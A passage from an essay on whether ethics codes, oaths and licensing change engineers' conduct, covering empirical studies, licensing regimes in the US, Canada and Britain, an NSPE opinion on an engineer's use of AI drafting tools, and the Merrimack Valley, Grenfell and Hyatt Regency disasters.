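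The experiment also left out most of what Davis thought made a code effective: colleagues who keep to it and penalties for breaking it. Participants had no colleagues in the experiment, and nobody would have shunned or expelled them for choosing badly. Most had no connection to ACM, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that it had a code. Reading a code once cannot reproduce years of training among people who share a standard. Some developers in the comparison group may already have absorbed such a standard, which would also shrink the difference between the groups.

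McNamara and colleagues tested ACM's claim that its code is meant to serve "as a basis for ethical decision making". Their participants did much what a developer does when consulting the code for guidance, but they answered a questionnaire, with no pressure from a manager or a deadline. If a code can't change people's answers under those conditions, it seems less likely to change what they do under pressure. The experiment counts against the idea that handing out a code produces a large change, but it gives little information about codes that professional bodies teach and enforce.

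### Having a code and enforcing it

The vignette method came from *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998), in which Cleek and Leonard surveyed 150 business students and concluded that company codes did not influence their decisions. Company codes differ from professional ones because an employer writes them and can dismiss people for breaking them. But researchers have studied company codes far more, and both kinds raise the question of whether a written rule changes conduct.

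Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of company codes in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008). About 35% found that codes work, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant one, and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that codes could be counterproductive. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to differences in how the studies defined codes, what goals they assumed codes had, and how they measured success.

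Tallies like this are also hard to interpret because a small study can miss a real effect. An experiment the size of McNamara and colleagues' would be counted as "no significant relationship" about three times in four even if the code changed answers by 12 points.

The positive studies have a different problem. In 61% of the 79 studies, researchers asked people how they perceived what happened at work. For example, in *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior*, Adams, Tashchian and Shore (2001) surveyed 465 people whose employers had a code and 301 whose employers had none. Those with a code rated their managers, colleagues and themselves as more ethical, and felt more encouraged to behave well. The survey measured how people see their workplace, so its results are closer to an effect on employees' trust than to a change in conduct.

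Even if the ratings were accurate, the code might not have caused the difference. If 80 of 100 well-run companies and 40 of 100 badly run ones wrote codes that had no effect, a survey would still find that two thirds of the companies with a code were well run, against a quarter of those without.

Experiments avoid this, but Kaptein and Schwartz found only five laboratory experiments among the 79 studies. In one, Hegarty and Sims asked 165 business students to make repeated decisions about whether to pay a kickback. Some had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour, while others had received one that didn't mention ethics. The first group behaved more ethically. These students knew what their boss wanted, which may matter more than any list of principles.

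Pooled results also suggest that employers need to do more than publish a code. A meta-analysis combines the effects measured in many studies, so it can detect a pattern that each is too small to show. One that covered more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but a clear one from enforcing it. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a doctoral dissertation that also pooled results, found benefits from enforcement and support by top management but, unlike the first analysis, from codes themselves as well.

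How managers use a code probably matters too. Kaptein (2009) proposed that a code's effect depends partly on its content and on how often the company communicates it. John Stevens, David Harrison and colleagues interviewed more than 300 senior financial officers to distinguish firms that kept their codes for show from firms that used them in strategic decisions. According to Newswise, pressure from market stakeholders, meaning people with economic ties to the firm, led firms to use their codes in these decisions. The finding rests on what executives reported, but it fits Davis's picture of a code as a rule that people follow when someone else is relying on it.

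This evidence suggests that the voluntary engineering societies are in a weak position to change their members' behavior. They can publish and teach a code, but they don't supervise anyone's work, and most members lose little if expelled.

### Oaths and moral reminders

An oath is a code that a person accepts aloud or in writing. Canadian engineers take one when they receive the iron ring. The psychological theory of self-concept maintenance (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) offers a reason why such a promise might work without any penalty. According to this theory, people cheat for gain, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A reminder of moral standards shortly before the temptation would therefore make small acts of cheating harder to excuse.

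One experiment with 229 participants tested whether a moral reminder reduces cheating. Participants searched number matrices for two numbers that added up to exactly 10, and could earn money for each matrix solved. Some could cheat because they took their answer sheets away and reported their own scores. Those who had no chance to cheat solved about 3.1 matrices on average. Among those who could cheat, people who had first tried to recall ten books from high school claimed 4.22. People who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed only 2.77, so the reminder seemed to eliminate the cheating.

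Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated that experiment with 5,786 participants, following a shared plan published in advance. People with the chance to cheat claimed 0.11 more matrices after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018, *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*). The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so any real reduction is unlikely to exceed 0.09 matrices, about a sixteenth of the original figure of 1.45. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the ACM experiment provides, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect of any practical size.

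The laboratories did not repeat the experiment most like a professional code. In a version that Ariely describes on his website, MIT students solved about four problems when someone checked their answers, and claimed about seven when they could shred the sheet. Another group first signed a statement that the survey fell under MIT's honour code, and their claims dropped to about the level of the checked group. The Ten Commandments experiment failed badly when repeated. That does not show that the honour code result is false, since recalling a religious text and signing a promise are different acts, but it is a reason for doubt because both experiments came from the same paper and the same theory.

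The evidence that it matters where people sign is weaker. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people cheated less when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Part of their evidence came from a car insurance company whose customers reported their mileage. In 2020 the same researchers, with two new collaborators, published further experiments that found no benefit. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

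Better evidence for oaths came in 2024, when Zickfeld and colleagues published *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They asked 44 researchers to propose, assess and select honesty oaths, then tested 21 of the oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played an online tax game in which they could keep real money by under-reporting their income. The 22 groups, one for each oath and one that took none, averaged nearly a thousand people each, compared with about fifty professionals in each half of the ACM experiment.

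Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. Neither experts nor lay people correctly predicted which oaths would work best. This is a warning for people who write professional pledges, since they normally choose the wording by judgment and never test it.

These oaths had an advantage over the usual professional pledge because each participant promised to be honest in a particular task and then did that task straight away. A Canadian engineer takes the obligation around graduation and may face the first serious conflict with a manager ten years later. The ACM/IEEE-CS code might come closer to the tested situation if the release form asked the engineer to declare that she had seen the results of every planned test. This may not work, but a company could find out by putting the declaration on a random half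 of its forms.

Workplace oaths tend to come with penalties for breaking them. Since 2015 Dutch bank employees have had to swear or affirm that they will act with integrity, and a disciplinary body can fine them or bar them from the industry. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* points out that such penalties make it hard to tell how much the promise itself contributes. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) reports that studies of oaths such as the Dutch bankers' and the one some MBA graduates take have produced mixed results.

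### A voluntary code measured in the field

The chemical industry is a rare case where researchers could measure what companies did after adopting a voluntary code. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the main American trade association for chemical makers introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Members committed to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those who ignored them.

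King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme by following more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each plant reported to the government by how harmful each chemical was, then compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Because dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, King and Lenox compared how fast members and non-members improved, not just how much they polluted. Members improved more slowly.

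That result matches Akerlof's worry about reputations shared by a group. If a careless company can join as easily as a careful one, it benefits from the programme's good name without spending anything on cleaner equipment.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that, from 1988 to 2001, membership in the voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper, they estimated that the programme cut the accident rate by about 69%, or three fewer accidents a year for every hundred plants.

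One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies may have used the programme's advice where it served their interests. This is an inference from comparing companies that chose to join with companies that didn't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference between them. But it suggests that a code without sanctions works best by giving know-how to people who already want the result. It is harder for a code to overrule a manager who wants to ship, which is what the engineer with the untested infusion pump needs.

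### What AI practitioners report

Researchers have recently asked many AI practitioners about ethics, but mostly about company policies and principles and seldom about the codes of professional bodies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. Some found bias in their systems by accident or discussed it only in casual conversation. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular testing for bias, specialist jobs and routine documentation, which a few employers count in performance reviews.

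One of the reviewed studies interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice is better than comparing different people in different years, but it still relies on self-reports.

Written rules appear to have contributed. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often told researchers that they first learned of the subject through a company policy or public debate. Europeans cited the EU's data protection law, and Australians their government's voluntary AI ethics principles. So a non-binding text can bring an issue to people's attention. It is less clear whether it does more, because the same years brought new regulation, public scandals and larger budgets for this kind of work.

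Awareness of ethics also does not always change how practitioners work. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lacked training and support from their employers, and that some worried documentation would become a box-ticking exercise. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) tested an ethics tool with people who work on autonomous driving and reported that practitioners accept that AI ethics is important but do not take it into account in their work. Participants often complained that the tool's language was still too general. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, also criticizes professional codes, including ACM's, as too general, and warns that companies can use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

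Few of these studies can show that a text changed how anyone acted. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Three observed practitioners at work (contextual inquiry), and two ran controlled experiments.

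## Licences and who may practise

A licence would have stopped the pump engineer's manager from taking the release form to an outsider only if the law had required a licence holder to sign it. United States law seldom requires this for work on a manufacturer's own products, so a licence would probably not have helped her.

### From degree to seal

American states license engineers in much the same way, though details differ. According to *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a candidate first earns a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme and passes the Fundamentals of Engineering exam. The candidate then completes four years of increasingly responsible work under a licensed engineer and passes a second exam, Principles and Practice of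 Engineering, in their own branch.

Many candidates fail the licensing exams, which the council NCEES writes for the state boards. Its yearly statistics, *Squared* (2026), record 57,902 sittings of the first exam and 29,838 of the second in the year to September 2025. In the civil engineering branches, between 59 and 71 per cent of first-time candidates passed the second exam. Some states license structural engineers separately, and their exam is much harder to pass. Of 342 people who took its in-depth section on vertical loads in buildings for the first time, 13 per cent passed.

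The new professional engineer, or P.E., may then put a seal on drawings, which is required for roads, bridges, tunnels, dams and building structures. She must have been in "responsible charge" of whatever she seals, meaning she made the engineering decisions or supervised the people who made them. She can't lawfully sell her stamp to a firm that has already finished the design. She answers personally for the work, so an injured person may be able to sue her as well as her employer. Most states also require continuing education, and a board can suspend or withdraw the licence for misconduct.

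A licence is weaker evidence of competence for any particular job. Theodore Cooper would probably have passed any exam of his day, but the Quebec Bridge was still beyond his abilities. Wilkinson (2026), writing from inside British fire engineers' professional institution, likewise argues in *A single construction regulator* that registration should not be confused with competence for a specific project. American law forbids engineers to take work outside their competence, but it relies mostly on their honesty, since they are usually the first to judge what they are competent to do.

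### The industrial exemption

Most engineers never need a professional engineer's seal. State laws commonly contain an "industrial exemption", which lets employees of manufacturers, utilities or other companies do engineering for their employer without a licence. NSPE counts 53 states and territories with a licensing exemption of some kind. It found 16 states that exempt public utilities, while the NTSB, using NCEES data, found 34. Perhaps NSPE counted only laws that name utilities, and the NTSB also counted general clauses that cover them.

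The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) defended the exemption in a position statement, arguing that it allows competent engineers to take charge of work without a licence, and that requiring them to hold licences in several states would burden them and their companies without making the public safer. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) takes the opposite view, that anyone in responsible charge of engineering that could affect public safety should be licensed. NSPE's members, who hold licences, have an interest in the question, as do ASME's corporate engineers.

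There is a decent argument for treating manufacturers differently. A car maker can crash fifty prototypes before it sells a single car, and complaints and recalls expose a faulty model. Engineers can't test a bridge to destruction before it opens, so safety depends more on checking the designer. But the argument doesn't cover utilities very well, because a plan to replace a gas main under a particular street is a one-off design, much like a bridge.

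NCEES reports 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025, but it counts an engineer licensed in five states five times. Its figure for licences held by residents of the issuing state, 537,991, also overstates the number of licensed engineers, because twelve jurisdictions did not separate residents from non-residents and NCEES counted all 174,254 of their licences as resident. In the other jurisdictions, 363,737 of 846,870 licences (43%) belonged to residents. If the same share holds in the twelve, they have about 75,000 resident licensees, and the national total is roughly 440,000 people. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the twelve include Ohio, Pennsylvania and Michigan, and large states tend to have a higher share of resident licensees.

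According to federal statistics, about 1.7 million people work in engineering occupations, not counting software developers. So at most about a quarter of American engineers are licensed, and probably fewer, because some licence holders have retired or moved into other work. If software developers, who are about as numerous as all the other engineers together, count as engineers, the share falls to about one in eight.

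### Three ways to regulate engineers

A law can protect a title, so that only registered people may use it, or a function, so that only registered people may do the work. The United States, Canada and Britain combine these in different ways.

| | American states | Canadian provinces and territories | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Professional engineer" protected; rules on plain "engineer" vary | "Engineer" generally protected | Anyone may use "engineer"; "Chartered Engineer" and a few similar titles protected |
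| Work | Reserved, with wide exemptions for company employees | Reserved, with narrower exemptions | Almost none reserved |
| Who decides | State boards, mostly appointed by governors | Self-governing professional regulators | Engineering Council, through professional institutions |
| Size | 1,021,124 licences, perhaps 440,000 people | More than 300,000 people, including trainees | About 230,000 people |

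Graduates of accredited programmes in Canada usually don't take technical exams like the American ones, but they must gain supervised experience and pass an exam on law and ethics. Canada also has exemptions. Ontario, for example, lets employees work without a licence on the machinery their employer uses to make its products. The software industry has also put pressure on the protected title "engineer", and in 2023 Alberta changed its law so that people could call themselves software engineers without registering.

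In Britain anyone may call themselves an engineer, including people who repair washing machines. The law does restrict a few jobs. For example, only civil engineers whom the government has appointed to special panels may supervise the design of large reservoirs. Otherwise registration is voluntary, and about 230,000 people have registered because employers or clients value the letters after their names.

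### Software engineers and the missing candidates

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were then working together to establish software engineering as a profession, and the Texas decision divided them. In 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. ACM withdrew from the joint committee in 2000 because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

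ACM argued mainly that the public would read a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce dependable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance. In O'Neill's terms, the licence would raise trust without evidence of trustworthiness. A practical objection was that the American exams assumed a general engineering education, and many good programmers had never studied statics or thermodynamics.

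Supporters went ahead with a national exam in software engineering. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote in support, and according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), NSPE, IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board developed the exam. Candidates first sat it in 2013. NCEES reported that five sittings drew 81 people and that only 19 registered for April 2018. The council's policy calls for a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and the software exam never came close to 50. NCEES ended it after April 2019. The closest remaining exam, in computer engineering, had 26 takers in 2024–25.

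Few software engineers took the exam, probably because they gained almost nothing from passing. Few laws reserved any software work for licensed people, and most programmers worked for companies whose employees were exempt anyway. Qualifying was also difficult, since candidates normally need four years under a licensed engineer, and few software teams had one. The 81 candidates are good evidence that boards and societies cannot create a licensed profession by offering an exam, but given these obstacles, they don't show much about what programmers think of professional standards.

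The British system suggests that professional registration can work without compulsion. Many engineers have volunteered for chartered status because some employers ask for it. American software employers never asked for the P.E., and with no law or customer demanding it either, the licence did not attract software engineers.

### Do licences make anything better?

Most research on licensing compares places with strict and lax rules, and most of it concerns services that one person buys from another. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies, and with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11.

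*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different dental licensing rules. A military dentist examined every recruit, including any who had not been able to afford a dentist at home. Recruits from strict states did not have healthier teeth, but prices were about 11 per cent higher in the states with the strictest rules.

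*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing midwives cut maternal mortality by about 7 per cent. American states and cities began to require licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the study could compare changes in mothers' deaths between places that had just adopted a rule and places that had not. This design is stronger than comparing strict and lax states at one date, and preventing deaths is close to the purpose of engineers' licences. But many midwives at that time had little formal training, so even a modest requirement could screen out dangerous practice. A rule that engineers with a degree must also pass two exams applies to people who already have much more training.

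Licensing can also make people less safe if it leaves too few practitioners. Carroll and Gaston (1981) compared American states in *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* and found more accidental electrocutions in those with stricter licensing of electricians. They attributed this to more people doing their own wiring where electricians are scarce. States differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

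The most recent large study, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020), examined an online marketplace for home repairs. It found that stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or more willingness to use the site again. Customers cared far more about reviews and price than about whether the site had verified a licence.

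It's hard to apply any of this to engineering, because almost nobody has studied engineers directly, and the existing work is mostly about their labour market. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018), for instance, examines engineers' pay and hours, which can't show whether their designs were safer.

Disasters are also too rare to provide good data on licence rules. The NTSB's report describes seven earlier accidents, over about fifty years, in which high-pressure gas got into low-pressure pipes. Merrimack Valley makes eight, or about one per state every 300 years. Even if a licence rule halved that rate, nobody could detect the change in one state's record. Smaller incidents would make better data. NiSource, which owned the Merrimack Valley system, had four other overpressure events and a near miss in fifteen years. A researcher could compare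 the rate of such events per mile of pipe in the 34 states that exempt utilities with the rate in the other states, before and after any state changes its law. The test would still be imperfect, because states with safer utilities may be more willing to pass strict laws.

### Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018 a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Regulators, the valves that limit the pressure of gas entering a neighbourhood, detect the pressure in the main through small pipes called sensing lines. The sensing lines for one regulator station were still connected to the old main. When the crew shut that main off, its pressure fell, and the station's two regulators opened fully, as designed. High-pressure gas flowed into homes, causing fires and explosions that killed an 18-year-old man, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131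 buildings.

The crew had followed its instructions, which did not mention moving the sensing lines. The engineer who had signed the plans had a degree but too little experience to sit the second licensing exam. Massachusetts exempted utilities, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plans.

Two months after the Merrimack Valley gas explosions, the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its licensing exemption for gas work. On 31 December 2018 the governor signed a law ending it for gas work that could pose a material risk to the public. In its final report the NTSB asked the other states with exemptions to do the same, listing 31 states at first and 34 after a correction in 2021. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* carried a complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair while most let unlicensed people design gas systems. Economists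 who dislike licensing also cite hairdressers, but as evidence that too many jobs require a licence.

The facts support the recommendation less than the headlines suggested. Two managers with P.E. licences reviewed and approved the project without noticing the omission. The company never asked the department that maintained the regulators to review the plans. A construction leader knew that the lines had to be moved and had emailed that department about it, but still signed all three reviews. The NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause and found that a formal analysis of how the system could fail would have exposed the danger.

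The argument for requiring a seal is that it puts one engineer in responsible charge of the design. Neither licensed manager was in charge of the project, so each could treat the review as one signature among several. An engineer who had to put her seal on the whole design, and could lose her licence over it, would have had more reason to ask where the sensing lines ran. The NTSB thought that a review by every department, together with a P.E.'s seal, would likely have caught the mistake. That is plausible, but the departmental review alone might have been enough. The NTSB also recommended that federal rules require overpressure protection that no single error can defeat. Such protection would have prevented the fires regardless of who signed the plans.

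In its comments on the Massachusetts rules, the American Public Gas Association (APGA, 2019) agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve drawings that affect safety, but disputed that a P.E. licence was the only way to verify that knowledge. Since January 2019, NiSource has applied a narrower requirement, demanding a seal on complex projects, such as those that change the system's pressure or need a temporary bypass, but not on routine connections.

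### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found failures across government and the construction industry. It also found that Britain had no consistent formal requirements for fire engineers, who work out how a building will resist fire and how its occupants will escape. It recommended that the law protect the profession and that an independent body set its standards, keep a register and regulate its members' conduct.

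The UK government accepted this in February 2025 and convened the Fire Engineers Advisory Panel, which backed protecting both the title and the function of fire engineers. In December, the government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) promised legislation to do so. Only registered people would be able to call themselves fire engineers or carry out certain work, above all preparing a building's fire safety strategy.

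Grenfell suggests why it matters to regulate the work as well as the title. "Architect" was already a protected title in Britain, but the inquiry still laid a very significant share of the responsibility on the architects who designed the tower's refurbishment. British law lets anyone design a building, as long as they don't call themselves an architect without being registered. If a register of fire engineers had reserved no work for its members, a builder could still have hired someone cheaper under another job title.

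In September 2026, more than nine years after the fire, anyone in Britain could still work as a fire engineer. By then the UK government had set up a transitional board to design the new system and offered universities £13 million to train more fire engineers. Its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) listed the recommendation on regulating the profession as in progress, and the government expected to carry out all the inquiry's recommendations by the end of 2029.

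Part of the delay comes from the problem Carroll and Gaston described. If the law required a registered fire engineer for every tall building tomorrow, there might not be enough of them, and owners might put off safety work while they waited. The government therefore plans to phase the rule in as their numbers grow. Wilkinson also warns that poor information or weak procurement can undermine highly competent professionals, a warning that also fits Merrimack Valley.

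### When the price is worth paying

The evidence on price favours critics of licensing. They usually argue that buyers should be free to choose a cheaper unlicensed service, but this argument applies poorly to engineering, because the people who died in Lawrence and at Grenfell had not chosen the engineers.

That is a reason to have some control, but it doesn't show that licensing is the best one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state's gas utilities spend an extra $2 million a year on licensed review, and that without it the state would suffer a $1 billion disaster once in 300 years, an average loss of $3.3 million a year. The review pays for itself if it prevents at least 60 per cent of such disasters. If it prevents only a tenth, the state would do better to spend the money on pressure-control equipment. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the real effect.

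The answer also depends on how much work the law reserves for licence holders. Requiring a licence of everyone who writes software or designs a toaster would cost a great deal and mostly duplicate testing. Far fewer people are affected if the law reserves work such as the fire safety strategy of a tower block or the plan for a pressure change in a gas network, and a named person is then responsible for decisions that can kill someone.

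## How professional ethics boards advise and punish

Licensing makes engineers accountable only if someone can judge their conduct and revoke their licences. State boards can do this, but they usually hear about a case after something has gone wrong. An engineer who wants advice beforehand, such as whether she may sign a form, is more likely to get it from a professional society. NSPE's ethics board only advises, while ACM has one committee that both advises members and judges complaints against them.

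### One case through NSPE's board

NSPE created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. NSPE's president appoints its seven members, all licensed engineers. The board has published more than 650 opinions, about nine a year. Engineers, public officials and members of the public can send in questions about real or hypothetical events. The board holds no hearing and takes the facts as given. It replaces names with labels such as Engineer A and Client W, so readers usually can't tell whether a case is real.

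NSPE's newsletter *PR PE Matters* announced five new opinions in September 2025, including Case 24-02, on AI. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes the case. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. The mentor who used to check A's drafts had retired, so A gave the client's information to an AI program to draft the report and used a new AI drafting tool to produce the plans.

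A checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was satisfied with the report, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

Much like a court, the board matched each fact to a clause and to its own earlier opinions. It judged the report "partly ethical, and partly unethical". A was competent in the subject and had checked the text as one would check an intern's draft, so the work stayed under A's direction and control. But A had breached the confidentiality clause by putting the client's information into the program without consent, and had left out citations to the technical sources.

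On the plans, the board relied on two older opinions. Case 90-6 had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, provided the work was under their direction and control. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised with the line "never designed a highway before? No problem" and began offering design services in a field he did not know. The board had ruled that unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgment. Engineer A, unlike the CD-ROM buyer, was competent, but had accepted the tool's output without proper checks. The board held that using the drafting tool was "not unethical per se" but that it was unethical to seal its output without staying in responsible charge.

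The board's reasoning is shaky where it treats giving data to "open-source" software as much the same as publishing it. Open source means that anyone may inspect and reuse a program's code, and an engineer can run such a program on her own computer without sending the data anywhere. Confidentiality depends on where the data goes, which the facts of the case leave unclear.

The board also contradicted itself on disclosure, which leaves engineers without a clear rule. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had shaped the work so much that the code's clause on giving credit warranted telling the client. In its conclusions, it found that A had "no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use" unless the contract required it, but advised engineers to consider disclosing anyway.

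Checking AI-generated plans raises a harder problem, because NSPE's definition of responsible charge excludes an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them. Under a strict reading, even a thorough check would fall short unless the engineer had set the constraints beforehand and made the main decisions. The board did recommend working that way, as one would with an intern. It also asserted that AI cannot replicate critical discussion or mentorship. That claim about current tools may not hold for later ones, but the ruling doesn't depend on it, because the law holds the person with the seal responsible however good the tool becomes.

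The opinion in Case 24-02 is not binding. The board concluded that Engineer A had broken licensing law, but it has no power to act on that conclusion, and the opinion names no one whom a state board could investigate. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that opinions are not legal advice and that those from before 1980 are of historical interest only. The opinion's influence therefore depends on engineers reading it. NSPE reprinted the case in its magazine as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), under the heading "You Be the Judge", with the questions placed before the board's answers. That seems a sensible way to teach, but nobody has measured whether readers then check their AI-generated plans more carefully.

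Licensing boards sometimes give advice too. In an advisory on AI software, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treated the software as a tool and noted that state law does not directly ban it. A Texas engineer has more reason to read this advisory than to read an NSPE opinion, because the board that issued it would also hear a complaint against her.

### ACM's committee

According to ACM, its Committee on Professional Ethics publicises and interprets the code, plans education for members, recommends updates and adjudicates complaints. The committee keeps case studies that apply the code to invented situations, and its "Ask an Ethicist" blog invites people to send in problems from their work. Its members also give talks and papers, including a 2024 conference presentation on using the code to close the "AI responsibility gap", the worry that no person answers for what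 an AI system does.

ACM's guidance is closer to teaching material than to case law. NSPE's board can cite an opinion from 1990 and explain why a new case differs, which helps an engineer predict how the board would answer her own question. ACM has much less precedent to draw on.

Under ACM's arrangement, a programmer who suspects that she has already broken the code may also hesitate to describe the problem to the committee, because it can punish her as well as advise her. NSPE avoids this drawback because its ethics board doesn't punish anyone.

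### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case in which engineers lost their right to practise through discipline followed a collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. Three suspended walkways crossed the lobby, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. On the evening of 17 July 1981, a year after the hotel opened, those two fell into a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

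Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, determined the cause of the collapse for the federal National Bureau of Standards. In the approved design, six long steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and the hollow steel cross-beams beneath each walkway rested on their own nuts and washers. The steel fabricator replaced the long rods with two sets of shorter ones. One set ran from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway's beams, and the other hung from those beams and held up the second-floor walkway.

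If each walkway put a load *P* on each of its connections, the connection at a fourth-floor beam carried *P* with the long rods, because it held up only the fourth-floor walkway, and 2*P* with the short rods, because it held up both. The rods near the roof carried 2*P* either way, which may be why the change looked harmless.

The connection was too weak even in the original design. Marshall and colleagues built and tested copies of it, and estimated that it would have had about 60 per cent of the strength expected under the city's building code. Doubling the load reduced that to about 30 per cent, so the walkways could support little more than their own weight from the first day. The investigators estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways, based on footage a television crew had filmed in the lobby minutes before the collapse. With the original rods, the connections would have held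 their weight.

Nobody had calculated whether the new connection would hold. Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. According to Hoke's account for ASCE, the fabricator asked for the change by telephone, and the project engineer approved it on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none came. The fabricator then became too busy and passed the drawings to an outside detailer, who assumed that someone had designed the connection. When the drawings came back, a technician reviewed them without doing calculations for the connection, and the project engineer made spot checks.

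Duncan testified that he had intended the fabricator to design the connection. But his drawings left out loads that had appeared in his preliminary sketches, and the fabricator assumed the connection's design was finished. Paul Munger, who chaired the state board that later heard the case, said, "Responsibility was delegated [at the Hyatt] but not really picked up", according to ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter*.

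### From the complaint to the revoked licences

The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984, more than two and a half years after the collapse. Before the board could discipline the engineers, a separate state tribunal, the Administrative Hearing Commission, had to decide whether there were grounds. The commission sat for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

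It found Duncan guilty of gross negligence over a structural drawing and his failure to review the fabricator's drawings, and of misconduct for assuring the architects that the connection was safe when he had not done the calculations. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures because he had sealed the drawings, and found him grossly negligent for not making sure that someone had reviewed them. It also found him guilty of unprofessional conduct for refusing to accept responsibility for the whole engineering project.

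The case then returned to the board to decide the penalty. On 22 January 1986 the two engineers pleaded to keep their licences, and hours later the board revoked the licences, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. The board also revoked their firm's certificate. The engineers appealed, and the Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in January 1988, six and a half years after the walkways fell.

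Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, discusses the appeal in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014). Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The court replied that Missouri's statute made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for them, regardless of custom. The firm's own procedures required a detailed check of this kind of connection, and the court treated the missing check as evidence of negligence. A company that ignores its own safety procedure may therefore be worse off in a disciplinary case than one that never wrote a procedure.

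The engineers also argued that they could not be disciplined for negligently designing the rods, because the rods had not failed. The court held that causation doesn't matter in discipline, because a licensing board judges the engineer's conduct. An injured person who sues must show that the engineer's error caused the injury.

A board can punish a dangerous design before it hurts anyone, but only if it learns of the design. The Hyatt's third-floor walkway hung from the roof on its own rods. It used the same type of connection as the walkways that collapsed and did not meet the building code either, but it stayed up. If the hotel had built only that walkway, the licensing board would probably never have heard of Gillum or Duncan.

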